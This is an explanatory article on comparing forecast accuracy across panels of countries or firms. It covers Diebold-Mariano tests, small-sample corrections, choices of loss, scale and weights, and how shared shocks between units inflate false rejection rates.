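# Comparing Forecast Accuracy on Panel Data: Tests, Pitfalls and Dependence Between Units

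## What is compared when two forecasts cover many units

Comparing forecasts means asking which of two or more sets of predictions came closer to the outcomes, and whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The data often form a panel, which records many units (countries, firms, products) at each of several dates. For example, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth and inflation forecasts for a large set of countries every year, and Consensus Economics collects private-sector forecasts for many of the same countries. *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) compares these two sources over 30 years and four forecast horizons.

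A data set of that kind holds thousands of pairs of forecasts. To judge which forecasts are more accurate, an analyst has to decide how to average over the pairs, and then how much to trust the average. The second decision is harder, largely because one event, such as a global financial crisis, can make the forecasts for most countries inaccurate in the same year.

### The basic objects

A unit is whatever the forecasts are about. The date is the period in which the outcome falls, and the horizon is the time from when the forecast is made to that date. If the IMF forecasts 2024 growth in 2022, the horizon is two years. The outcome of unit $i$ at date $t$ is $y_{it}$, and the two forecasts of it are $\hat y_{1,it}$ and $\hat y_{2,it}$. There are $n$ units and up to $T$ dates. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so forecast 1 has error $e_{1,it} = y_{it} - \hat y_{1,it}$,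 and likewise for forecast 2.

A loss function $L$ turns each error into a cost. Most empirical work uses the squared error, which makes one large miss more costly than several small ones; the absolute error is a common alternative. The loss differential is the difference between the two costs for the same unit and date:

$$d_{it} = L(e_{1,it}) - L(e_{2,it}).$$

A positive loss differential means forecast 1 had the larger loss, which favours forecast 2. Suppose country A grew by 2.0% in year 1, when forecast 1 was 3.5% and forecast 2 was 3.0%. The errors are −1.5 and −1.0, the squared errors are 2.25 and 1.00, and the loss differential is 1.25. This is the first entry in the table below, whose figures are all invented.

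| Loss differential | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Country mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Country B | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Country C | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Year mean | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The overall mean of 0.25 favours forecast 2, but forecast 1 did better for country C and, on average, in year 2. Twelve numbers this scattered could easily have a mean of 0.25 even if neither forecast had any lasting advantage, so the comparison needs a test.

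Nothing in the table depends on where the forecasts came from. A statistical model may have produced them, or a committee, or a survey. The usual tests make their assumptions about the loss differentials directly, as Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2024), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data*, stress: the errors themselves may drift over time, so long as the drift does not carry over into the differentials. (Forecasts from models whose parameters somebody had to estimate raise extra problems, which come up much later.)

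### The Diebold-Mariano test for one series

For a single row of such a table, with many more years in it, the subscript $i$ can be dropped. The standard test for this case goes back to Diebold and Mariano (1991), *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, a discussion paper whose journal version appeared in 1995. Earlier tests were much more restrictive. Diebold and Mariano let the user pick almost any loss function, including asymmetric ones, and allowed forecast errors that are not normally distributed, do not average zero, and are correlated over time and between the two forecasts. Allowing correlation between the forecasts matters a good deal in practice, since two forecasters of the same economy tend to make similar mistakes.

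The null hypothesis is equal predictive accuracy, $E(d_t) = 0$. The calculation starts with the average loss differential, $\bar d = T^{-1}\sum_t d_t$. The next ingredient is a measure of how much $\bar d$ would vary from sample to sample. If the differentials were independent over time, their ordinary variance would be enough. When a high value tends to follow a high value, each new date brings less fresh information, and the variance has to include that effect. Let $\gamma_j$ be the autocovariance at lag $j$, meaning the covariance between $d_t$ and $d_{t-j}$. Then

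$$\mathrm{Var}(\sqrt{T}\,\bar d) = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(1 - \frac{j}{T}\right)\gamma_j ,$$

and as $T$ grows this approaches the long-run variance, $\omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j\ge 1}\gamma_j$. With an estimate $\hat\omega^2$ in hand, the test statistic is

$$DM = \sqrt{T}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega}.$$

If the null is true, $DM$ approximately follows the standard normal distribution in large samples. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects equal accuracy when $|DM|$ exceeds 1.96.

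This requires the loss differential to have a stable mean and only weak dependence over time, so that distant dates are nearly unrelated. There is a good reason to expect some dependence at horizons beyond one period. Consider forecasts two years ahead. The forecast for 2022, made at the end of 2020, misses whatever surprises arrive in 2021 and 2022. The forecast for 2023, made a year later, misses the surprises of 2022 and 2023. The surprise of 2022 enters both errors, so neighbouring errors are correlated even if the forecaster did everything right. The forecast for 2024 misses only 2023 and 2024 and has no surprise in common with the forecast for 2022. In general the errors of optimal $h$-step forecasts under squared loss are correlated up to lag $h-1$ and no further. Diebold and Mariano accordingly proposed to estimate the long-run variance from the first $h-1$ sample autocovariances:

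$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j .$$

In an invented example, forty quarterly forecasts, each two quarters ahead, have a mean loss differential of 0.35, with a variance of 1.0 and a first autocovariance of 0.4. An analyst who ignores the autocovariance gets a test statistic of $\sqrt{40}\times 0.35 = 2.21$ and concludes that forecast 2 is better. Including the autocovariance raises the long-run variance to 1.8 and lowers the statistic to 1.65, which is below the significance threshold.

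### Size, power and short samples

A test's size is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, and its power is how often it rejects a false one. A test with a nominal size of 5% but an actual size of 20% finds too many "significant" differences between forecasters who are equally good, while a test with low power often misses real differences.

The normal approximation is reliable only with many dates, and forecast records are often short. A widely used correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold replaces the factor $\sqrt{T}$ in the statistic with $\sqrt{T + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/T}$ and takes critical values from Student's t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom. In the example above, it lowers the statistic from 1.65 to 1.59 and raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 2.02.

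Even with the correction, the estimate $\hat\omega^2$ can be negative when $h$ exceeds 1, in which case the statistic cannot be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated 10,000 samples for each of many combinations of sample size and horizon. For forecasts six steps ahead, about 20% of the estimates were negative with 16 dates, and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which amounts to automatic rejection in a two-sided test. In the worst cases, a nominal 10% test using that rule rejected a true null in almost half the samples.

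For multi-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues recommend a variance estimate proposed by Coroneo and Iacone. It averages the strength of the $m$ slowest cycles in the loss differential and cannot be negative. The test takes its critical values from a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom, so with 40 dates and $m = 3$ the 5% threshold is 2.45. The test's size stayed below 12% at a nominal 10% level, except with eight dates and highly correlated errors, where the result depended on the choice of $m$. For one-step forecasts, the older corrected test is the better choice because its variance estimate cannot be negative there, its size was close to nominal and its power was higher.

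None of these repairs fully corrects for stronger autocorrelation, which typically arises when a good forecast is compared with a naive benchmark. A constant forecast of 2% inflation is wrong in the same direction for as long as inflation stays on one side of 2%, so the loss differential stays high or low for long stretches. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the power of the Diebold-Mariano test falls as this persistence rises. Past a certain point, the statistic behaves the same way whether or not the null is true, and the test frequently rejects a true null. In the paper's application to euro-area inflation, a simple autoregressive model (one that predicts inflation from its own last value) was more accurate at short horizons than the constant 2% forecast, but the test still failed to reject equal accuracy. It may therefore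 be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor one than that it beats one nearly as good. Coroneo and Iacone suggest first checking the loss differential with a unit root test, which tests whether a series wanders without returning to a fixed mean.

Researchers are still developing the single-series test. In *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, for example, Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) propose a variant for evaluators who know nothing about the forecasting method.

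### From one series to a panel

Twenty years of annual forecasts for one country give 20 loss differentials, which is close to the range where these tests become unreliable. The same forecasts for 100 countries give 2,000. Applied researchers were pooling loss differentials across countries well before there was much theory for it, sometimes because a couple of years of quarterly forecasts gave too few dates to test any country alone. The 2,000 differentials may hold far less than 100 times the information of the 20, depending on how strongly they are correlated across countries.

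Economists first used panels of forecasts to test whether forecasters were rational, meaning that they made correct use of the information available at the time, rather than to compare accuracy. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, studied a panel of professional forecasters who were all predicting one economy's price level. In a companion article for undergraduates, *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, they explain that one can test rationality by checking whether the forecast errors were predictable. Unlike most earlier studies, Keane and Runkle did not reject rationality, partly, they say, because their estimate of the sampling variance allowed for errors that are correlated across individuals. An inflation surprise affects every forecaster's error at once, so treating the errors as independent would have exaggerated the evidence against rationality.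 Davies and Lahiri (1995) worked on data with the same structure.

Neither study compared the accuracy of rival forecasts, and Qu and colleagues note that the literature on forecast efficiency offered no systematic way to do so. Akgun and colleagues point out that the earlier panels had many forecasters and one target, whereas a comparison of the IMF with a rival has two forecasters and many targets. By 2009, researchers forecasting the world economy had adapted the Diebold-Mariano test to two forecasts of many countries, on the simple assumption that the loss differentials of different countries are independent. More general tests, which allow for dependence between countries, followed about a decade later. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu developed one set. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) circulated another in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* and applied it to growth forecasts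 from the IMF and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

### Three meanings of "equally accurate"

For one series there is only one null hypothesis to test. A panel offers several, because forecast 1 can be better for some units and worse for others. Let $\mu_i = E(d_{it})$ be the expected loss differential of unit $i$, constant over time for simplicity. Under the overall null, the two forecasts are equally accurate on average over all units and dates:

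$$\bar\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i = 0.$$

For the group null, sort the units into $G$ groups, with $n_g$ units in group $g$. Equal accuracy must then hold on average inside every group:

$$\bar\mu_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\mu_i = 0 \quad \text{for all } g = 1,\dots,G.$$

The joint null is the strictest, with equal accuracy for each single unit: $\mu_i = 0$ for all $i$.

The joint null implies the group null, and the group null implies the overall null, but neither converse holds. Suppose that $\mu_i = +0.5$ in each of ten advanced economies, where forecast 2 is better, and $\mu_i = -0.5$ in each of ten developing economies, where forecast 1 is better. The overall mean is zero, so the overall null is true, and a correct 5% test of it will reject 5% of the time, however many years of data accumulate. The group null and the joint null are both false. Differences can also cancel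 within a group. If $\mu_i$ were $+0.3$ for five of the economies in each group and $-0.3$ for the other five, the group null would hold as well and only the joint null would fail.

Which null to test depends on the purpose of the comparison. Akgun and colleagues consider the overall null especially plausible when the units are random draws from a population, such as firms in a sample, and no particular unit is of interest. With countries, the differences between groups are often of interest. Qu and colleagues give the example of the IMF, which may know more than private forecasters about developing economies, and particularly about countries in its lending programmes, but have no such advantage for advanced economies. They apply the same reasoning to time. A central bank's forecasts might be better than private ones only during financial crises, and an average over all years could hide that.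 In these examples the researcher chooses the groups or periods beforehand. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues, 2025) covers the harder case in which the groups have to be estimated from the data.

Whether the overall null holds also depends on which economies are in the panel. If the two group means stay at +0.5 and −0.5 but the panel contains 15 advanced economies and five developing ones, the overall mean becomes +0.25. Forecast 2 is then more accurate on average, although neither forecaster's performance has changed in either group.

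## How the choice of loss, scale and weights decides what the average means

A pooled average gives every loss differential a weight, even if the analyst never chooses one. The plain mean of squared-error differentials gives all countries and years equal weight, but countries with large errors contribute most of the total. The average and any test of it therefore mainly reflect those countries.

### One volatile country among nine stable ones

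In an invented panel of inflation forecasts for ten countries, nine countries have low, stable inflation. Forecast 1 misses by 1.0 percentage point in each of these, and forecast 2 misses by 0.5. In the tenth country, inflation is high and erratic, and forecast 1 misses by 10 points and forecast 2 by 12.

| | Squared-error differential | Absolute-error differential |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine stable countries | 1.00 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
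| High-inflation country | 100 − 144 = −44 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Mean of all ten | −3.725 | 0.25 |

Forecast 2 halves the error in nine countries out of ten, yet forecast 1 has the lower mean squared error across the whole set. If the loss from an error rises with its square, and at the same rate in every country, forecast 1 is the better choice for the set as a whole. An analyst who wants to know which forecast does better in most countries needs a different average.

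The tenth country also dominates the uncertainty. Suppose the squared-error differential has a standard deviation of 1 in each stable country and 60 in the volatile one, and the countries are independent. The variance of the ten-country mean in a single year is $(9\times 1^2 + 60^2)/10^2 = 36.1$. The volatile country contributes 99.8% of this variance, so the pooled test is in effect a test on that country alone.

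Akgun and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared IMF inflation forecasts with a random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay at its last value. They dropped Brazil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nicaragua, Peru and Venezuela, which had all had hyperinflation. In four of these countries, the random walk was very inaccurate for at least one year, while in Nicaragua the IMF did much worse than the random walk. Their conclusions cover only the remaining 127 countries, for which absolute and squared loss still lead to different results.

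### Changing the loss

Doubling an error doubles its absolute loss but quadruples its squared loss. In the table, switching to absolute loss is enough to give the average the same sign as the differentials in the nine stable countries, but it would not always do so. If the errors in the tenth country were 20 and 25 points, its absolute-error differential would be −5 and the overall mean would be −0.05, which has the opposite sign to the nine stable countries.

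The ideal forecast also depends on the loss. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The two differ when outcomes are skewed, as inflation is in a country where it sometimes jumps. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes machine-learning papers that compare all methods by absolute error, although the new method was trained on absolute error and its rivals on squared error. Part of any advantage the new method shows comes from its training target.

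Squared loss has one advantage that Akgun and colleagues mention when they use it for growth forecasts: it is robust to errors in measuring the outcome. If a measurement error $u$ enters the recorded outcome, the differential becomes

$$(e_1+u)^2 - (e_2+u)^2 = e_1^2 - e_2^2 + 2u(e_1 - e_2).$$

The last term averages zero if $u$ has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated with the gap between the two forecasts. Under absolute loss, the effect of $u$ does not cancel in this way.

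### Scaling by the unit's own variability

Another remedy is to divide each unit's losses by a measure of how hard that unit is to predict. With squared loss and a standard deviation $s_i$ for the outcome of unit $i$, the null hypothesis becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mu_i}{s_i^2} = 0 .$$

If $s_i$ is 1 in the stable countries and 20 in the volatile one, the volatile country's differential shrinks from −44 to −0.11, and the overall mean becomes 0.66, in favour of forecast 2. Scaling therefore weights the countries in proportion to $1/s_i^2$. A one-point inflation error now counts for much less in the volatile country, which suits a study of forecasting skill better than it suits an investor who loses the same amount per point everywhere.

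Some researchers divide by the average level of the series instead. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this does not solve the problem for series with strong trends. If a firm's sales grow from 10 to 1,000 units, the errors of the last few years will dominate the firm's average error whatever single number the analyst divides by.

A popular scale is the average error of a naive forecast, which, like the random walk, repeats the last observed value. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it as the standard. Suppose unit $i$ has $R_i$ observations in a training period before the evaluation starts. Its scale is

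$$Q_i = \frac{1}{R_i - 1}\sum_{s=2}^{R_i}\left|y_{is} - y_{i,s-1}\right| ,$$

and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the average of $|e_{it}|/Q_i$ over all units and dates. For seasonal data, the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives a version in which the naive forecast repeats the value from the same season of the previous cycle.

Hyndman and Koehler tried the common measures on three ordinary series, including Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant. MASE was the only one they could use for all three, because the others involved division by zero. A MASE of 2 means that the forecast errors are on average about twice as large as the naive one-step errors in the training period. A forecast made several periods ahead can have a MASE above 1 and still be more accurate than a naive forecast at the same horizon, because the scale is always a one-step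 error.

To compare two forecasts, the analyst tests the mean of $(|e_{1,it}| - |e_{2,it}|)/Q_i$. Franses (2015) supports MASE in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, arguing that it fits the Diebold-Mariano framework, whereas various other criteria lack the moment properties that the test relies on.

MASE can still fail when $Q_i$ is close to zero. Suppose a country's inflation moved by only 0.1 points a year in the training period because its currency was pegged to another. If the peg then breaks, a 5-point error becomes a scaled error of 50, and one country again dominates the average. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, point out that very small denominators are most likely in short series.

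### Percentages and ratios

The percentage error divides each error by the outcome. It is undefined when the outcome is zero and very large when the outcome is close to zero. For example, if an economy grows by 0.1% and the forecast was 1.1%, the error is 1,000%. Even so, Hewamalage and colleagues regularly find papers that use the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for series with values between −1 and 1.

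Even for outcomes well above zero, MAPE favors forecasts that are too low. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example in which the outcomes are spread evenly between 10 and 50. The best forecast under a symmetric loss is 30, but a forecast of 22 has a lower MAPE, because a miss of 10 units is a 100% error when the outcome is 10 and only a 20% error when it is 50.

One can also divide one forecast's error by the other's at the same date. The denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero by chance, and Hyndman and Koehler note that such relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance. A null hypothesis about their mean therefore makes no sense.

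Averaging errors over dates before dividing is safer, but the arithmetic mean of the resulting ratios still depends on which forecast is in the denominator. Let $r_i$ be the mean absolute error of forecast 2 for unit $i$ divided by that of forecast 1, so that values below 1 favour forecast 2. If $r_i$ is 1/2 for one unit and 2 for another, the arithmetic mean is 1.25, and forecast 2 looks 25% worse. If we invert the ratios, the mean is again 1.25, but now forecast 1 looks 25% worse. Davydenko and Fildes show that MASE is biased in favour of the naive forecast for the same reason, since it is a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios with the naive forecast's error in the denominator.

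They recommend the geometric mean instead, with each unit weighted by its number of dates $T_i$:

$$\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i T_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i T_i}\right).$$

The ratios 1/2 and 2 now average to 1, and the ranking is the same whichever forecast is in the denominator. In the ten-country panel, $r_i$ is 0.5 in the nine stable countries and 1.2 in the volatile one, so the geometric mean is 0.55. The null hypothesis is that the average log ratio is zero. Halving a tiny error in one country makes up for doubling a huge error in another, which may not reflect how much the errors matter.

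Each ratio should cover several dates. With only one date per unit, the measure favours forecasts that make many tiny errors and a few very large ones. Davydenko and Fildes simulate one forecast with heavy-tailed errors and another with normally distributed errors. The heavy-tailed forecast has a 10% higher root mean squared error, but the geometric mean of the individual error ratios is 0.76, which favours it. In their experiments, this bias became negligible with more than four dates per unit.

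To test a geometric mean, Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, suggest applying the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to one weighted log ratio per series. The test treats the series as independent, which is a strong assumption when the same shock can affect many of them.

The choice between these measures can reverse a practical conclusion. Davydenko and Fildes studied monthly sales forecasts for 412 products of a European maker of household and personal care goods. Software produced a statistical forecast, and company experts adjusted 4,779 of the 6,882 forecasts. These are the results for the adjusted cases:

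| Measure | Statistical forecast | After adjustment | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error | 48% | 57% | Statistical |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25% | 20% | Adjusted |
| Mean absolute error divided by mean sales | 0.36 | 0.37 | Statistical |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 | Adjusted |
| Geometric mean of error ratios | 1.00 | 0.90 | Adjusted |

The experts' upward adjustments tended to reduce accuracy most in months when sales turned out low. MAPE divides each error by actual sales, so the low sales magnified these errors. This helps explain why MAPE got worse while the typical error improved.

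### Ranks and win rates

The win rate is the percentage of cases in which one forecast came closer to the outcome than the other. It needs no scaling, and no outlier can dominate it. In the ten-country example, Forecast 2 has a win rate of 90%. The null hypothesis is now that each forecast is equally likely to be closer. The size of the errors no longer matters, so a forecast that wins narrowly nine times and then misses by a wide margin still has a win rate of 90%.

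Ties can also make win rates misleading. If two methods give identical forecasts in 40% of cases, method A is closer in 35% and method B is closer in 25%, then A has a win rate of only 35% even though it wins more often than B. With more than two methods, analysts sometimes average each method's rank. Hyndman and Koehler leave ranks out of their comparison because ranks depend on how many methods are included and, like win rates, don't measure the size of the errors.

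### How much each unit should count

After choosing the loss and the scale, the analyst still has to choose explicit weights $w_i$ that sum to one. The null hypothesis is then $\sum_i w_i\mu_i = 0$. The usual choices of weights differ in what counts as the typical case.

| Equal weight for each | Weight of unit $i$ | The average describes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | $T_i / \sum_j T_j$ | a forecast drawn at random from the records |
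| Unit | $1/n$ | a unit drawn at random |
| Group | $1/(G\,n_g)$ | a unit drawn at random from a randomly drawn group |
| Dollar of output | share of total GDP | a dollar of output drawn at random |

The average over observations equals the average over units in a balanced panel, where every unit has the same number of dates. In an unbalanced panel, long series can dominate the average over observations. Suppose two countries have 100 dates each and eight have 10 each. The two long series make up 20% of the countries but 71% of the observations. If the expected differential is −0.3 in the long series and +0.2 in the short ones, the average over observations is −0.16, which favours forecast 1, while the average over countries is +0.10, which favours forecast 2.

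Weighting countries equally makes the average less precise, because the noisy means of short series count as much as the means of long ones. If all 280 observations are independent with the same variance, the country-weighted average has 2.3 times the variance of the observation-weighted one. The same trade-off between equal weight and precision arises in leaderboards that combine forecasting datasets of very different sizes.

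The growth forecasts that Akgun and colleagues examined show how far group and economic weights can move an average. With the OECD as forecast 1 and the IMF as forecast 2, the mean squared-error differential was 0.079 in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and −0.014 in the 22 other countries. With equal weight per country, the overall mean was 0.009. Equal weight per group would raise it to 0.033. The G7 produced almost 70% of the 29 countries' combined GDP, so giving the G7 mean a weight of 0.7 would raise the average further, to about 0.05. (The differences were not statistically significant, either overall or by group.)

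Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of units in the average. If the units are independent and equally noisy, the weighted average is as precise as an equally weighted one over $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ units. When one of ten countries has half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, that number is 3.6.

### These units, or the population they came from

We can use an average over 20 firms to judge which forecast was more accurate for those firms, or which would be more accurate for firms of this kind in general. The estimate is the same in both cases, but its uncertainty is different.

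Suppose the expected differentials $\mu_i$ vary across the population with variance $\sigma_\mu^2$, and each observation adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. For these particular firms, the differences between the $\mu_i$ are part of what the average describes, so only the noise creates uncertainty. For the population, the luck of the draw matters as well:

$$\text{these units: } \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nT}, \qquad \text{population: } \frac{\sigma_\mu^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{nT}.$$

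With 20 firms, 50 dates, $\sigma_\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 2$, the standard error is 0.063 for these firms and 0.128 for the population. A mean differential of 0.20 then gives test statistics of 3.2 and 1.6. Adding dates would not reduce the population standard error much, because it cannot fall below 0.112 unless the panel has more firms.

In their panel tests, Akgun and colleagues subtract each unit's mean from its loss differentials. This removes lasting differences between units from the variance, so the standard error suits a conclusion about the units in the panel. Comparisons of country forecasts usually need this kind of conclusion, since the panel often contains most of the countries of interest. With a sample of firms or products, an analyst who wants to generalise should add the variance between units, unless there is reason to think that $\mu_i$ is the same for all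 of them. The formula with this added variance also assumes a random sample. If a company tests a forecasting method only on its best-selling products, it cannot use any standard error to judge how the method performs on the rest.

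## How shared shocks exaggerate the evidence

The standard errors in the previous section treated the noise in each loss differential as independent of the others, which is rarely realistic for forecasts of many countries. The OECD's growth forecasts for 2007 to 2012 were systematically too high, and Akgun and colleagues note a similar tendency at the IMF. A test that counts every country hit by the global financial crisis as separate evidence will find statistically significant differences between equally good forecasters far too often.

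### How a shock reaches the loss differential

A crisis that both forecasters miss does not necessarily favour either of them. Suppose forecast 1 for country $i$ is always $g_i$ points higher than forecast 2, so that $e_{1,it} = e_{2,it} - g_i$. With squared loss, the differential is

$$d_{it} = (e_{2,it} - g_i)^2 - e_{2,it}^2 = g_i^2 - 2g_i\,e_{2,it}.$$

A recession makes $e_{2,it}$ negative, which raises the differential wherever forecast 1 was more optimistic. If forecast 1 is half a point higher than forecast 2 and growth comes in 4 points below forecast 2, the differential is 4.25, compared with 0.25 in a year when forecast 2 is exactly right.

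If forecast 1 is more optimistic for every country, a worldwide recession favours forecast 2 everywhere. The loss differentials of two countries are then exactly as correlated as their forecast errors. If forecast 1 is more optimistic for half the countries and more pessimistic for the rest, the recession pushes the differentials in opposite directions, and most of the effect cancels in the overall average. The amount of independent evidence in a comparison therefore depends on the correlation between the loss differentials rather than between the forecast errors.

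### The variance of the pooled mean

Suppose that every loss differential has variance $s^2$, that any two units have correlation $r$ at the same date, and that differentials at different dates are uncorrelated. Let $\bar d_t$ be the average over the $n$ units at date $t$. Its variance contains $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d_t) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2\right] = \frac{s^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right].$$

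Averaging over $T$ uncorrelated dates divides this by $T$, so the pooled mean $\bar d$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{s^2}{nT}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right].$$

An analyst who assumes independence uses $s^2/(nT)$ and leaves out the factor in brackets, which grows with the number of units. As $n$ increases, the true variance approaches $r s^2/T$ instead of zero, so beyond some point extra units hardly reduce it.

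The effective number of units is the number of independent units that would give an equally precise average:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

If $r$ is positive, $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$. With 100 countries and a correlation of 0.2, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 4.8. Over 20 years, the 2,000 loss differentials carry about as much information as 96 independent ones.

If each differential has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.022 assuming independence, but the true value is 0.102, 4.6 times as large. A mean differential of 0.10 then appears to have a test statistic of 4.5 instead of the correct 0.98. Adding more countries with the same correlation could not reduce the standard error below 0.100, but another 20 years of data for the same 100 countries would reduce it to 0.072.

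The formula also gives the false rejection rate. Under the null hypothesis of equal accuracy, the test statistic should have a standard deviation of 1, but here it has one of 4.6. It therefore falls outside ±1.96 about 67% of the time instead of 5%. In general, with $\Phi$ as the cumulative standard normal distribution, the rate is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.96}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}\right).$$

The table gives the effective number of units for several values of $n$ and $r$, with the false rejection rate of a nominal 5% test in brackets.

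| Correlation $r$ | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 (6%) | 50 (16%) | 91 (55%) |
| 0.05 | 6.9 (10%) | 17 (42%) | 20 (78%) |
| 0.20 | 3.6 (24%) | 4.8 (67%) | 5.0 (89%) |
| 0.50 | 1.8 (40%) | 2.0 (78%) | 2.0 (93%) |

A correlation of 0.01 would be too small to see in a plot of any two units, but with 1,000 units it makes the test wrong more than half the time.

The correlation can differ between pairs. In general, $r$ is the average covariance divided by the average variance, which equals the average correlation over all pairs when the variances are equal. If $r$ is slightly negative, the test that assumes independence rejects too rarely, but $r$ cannot fall below $-1/(n-1)$. Positive values are not so tightly limited.

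One can estimate the effective number of units by dividing the average variance of the individual units' differentials over time by the variance of the date averages. For the invented countries A, B and C, the yearly means were 0.50, −0.25, 0.75 and 0.00, which have a variance of 0.21. The average variance of the three countries' own differentials is 0.28. The three countries are therefore worth about 1.3 independent ones, and the test statistic for the overall mean of 0.25 falls from 1.64 to 1.10. (Four years are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for a longer panel.)

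### Checking the formula against simulations

Akgun and colleagues measured the false rejection rate of a test that assumes independence between units. They simulated 2,000 panels for each combination of 10 to 100 units and 10 to 100 dates, with two equally accurate forecasts. In one of their designs, two common factors affect the loss differential of every unit:

$$d_{it} = \xi\,(\lambda_{1i} f_{1t} + \lambda_{2i} f_{2t} + \varepsilon_{it}).$$

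Here $f_{1t}$ and $f_{2t}$ are independent shocks with variance 1, and the loadings $\lambda_{1i}$ and $\lambda_{2i}$ vary across units with mean 1 and variance 0.2. The remaining error $\varepsilon_{it}$ has an average variance of 1, and the constant $\xi$ does not affect the correlations. Each factor adds 1.2 to a unit's variance, so the total before scaling is 3.4. Each factor also adds 1 to the covariance between two units, so their correlation is about 2/3.4, or 0.59.

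That correlation is enough to predict the false rejection rates. The last column gives the lowest and highest simulated rates across the different numbers of dates.

| Units | Effective units | Predicted rate | Simulated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 43% | 43–49% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 57% | 57–62% |
| 30 | 1.7 | 64% | 64–68% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 72% | 72–74% |
| 100 | 1.7 | 80% | 79–82% |

The fit is close, especially since the prediction ignores some local correlation in $\varepsilon_{it}$ and the noise in the estimated variance.

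Adding more dates does not solve the problem. With 100 units, the false rejection rate was 79.9% over 10 dates and 80.0% over 100 dates. Qu and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1,000 dates and still found rates between 45% and 80%. More dates shrink the true and reported standard errors of the pooled mean in the same proportion, so the reported one remains too small by the same factor.

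The second design of Akgun and colleagues has no common factors. The units lie on a grid, and each forecast error depends partly on the errors of neighbouring units. The same test rejected a true null between 10% and 14% of the time, and the rate did not rise with the number of units. These rates imply an average correlation of roughly 0.07 with 10 units but only 0.006 with 100. In a larger grid, most pairs are far apart and almost unrelated. The average correlation falls about as fast as the number of units rises, so the factor $1+(n-1)r$ stays near 1.6.

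### Weak and strong dependence

The two designs are examples of strong and weak cross-sectional dependence. The formal definition comes from Chudik, Pesaran and Tosetti (2009), in *Weak and Strong Cross Section Dependence and Estimation of Large Panels*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2011. Consider a weighted average over the units at one date, $\sum_i w_i d_{it}$, in which no single unit dominates. More precisely, each weight is at most some constant divided by $n$. Dependence is weak if, for every such choice of weights,

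$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i d_{it}\right) = 0 .$$

It is strong if there is at least one such choice for which the variance stays above some positive number however large $n$ becomes.

The definition covers all weights because a common shock can cancel out under equal weights. In the earlier example, forecast 1 is too optimistic for half the countries and too pessimistic for the other half. The effect of a worldwide recession cancels in the equally weighted average, but not in the average over either half. This dependence is strong and would distort a test of the group null even if it did not affect a test of the overall null.

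Equivalently, dependence is strong if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the units' differentials grows in proportion to $n$. When all pairs have the same positive correlation $r$, this eigenvalue is $s^2[1+(n-1)r]$, which is $s^2$ times the factor from the variance formula.

Common factors are the usual source of strong dependence. A global recession can link Chile and Poland as closely as two neighbouring countries. In spatial models, by contrast, the effect of one unit on another fades with distance. Chudik and Pesaran (2013), in *Large Panel Data Models with Cross-Sectional Dependence*, point out that almost all models in the spatial literature imply weak dependence.

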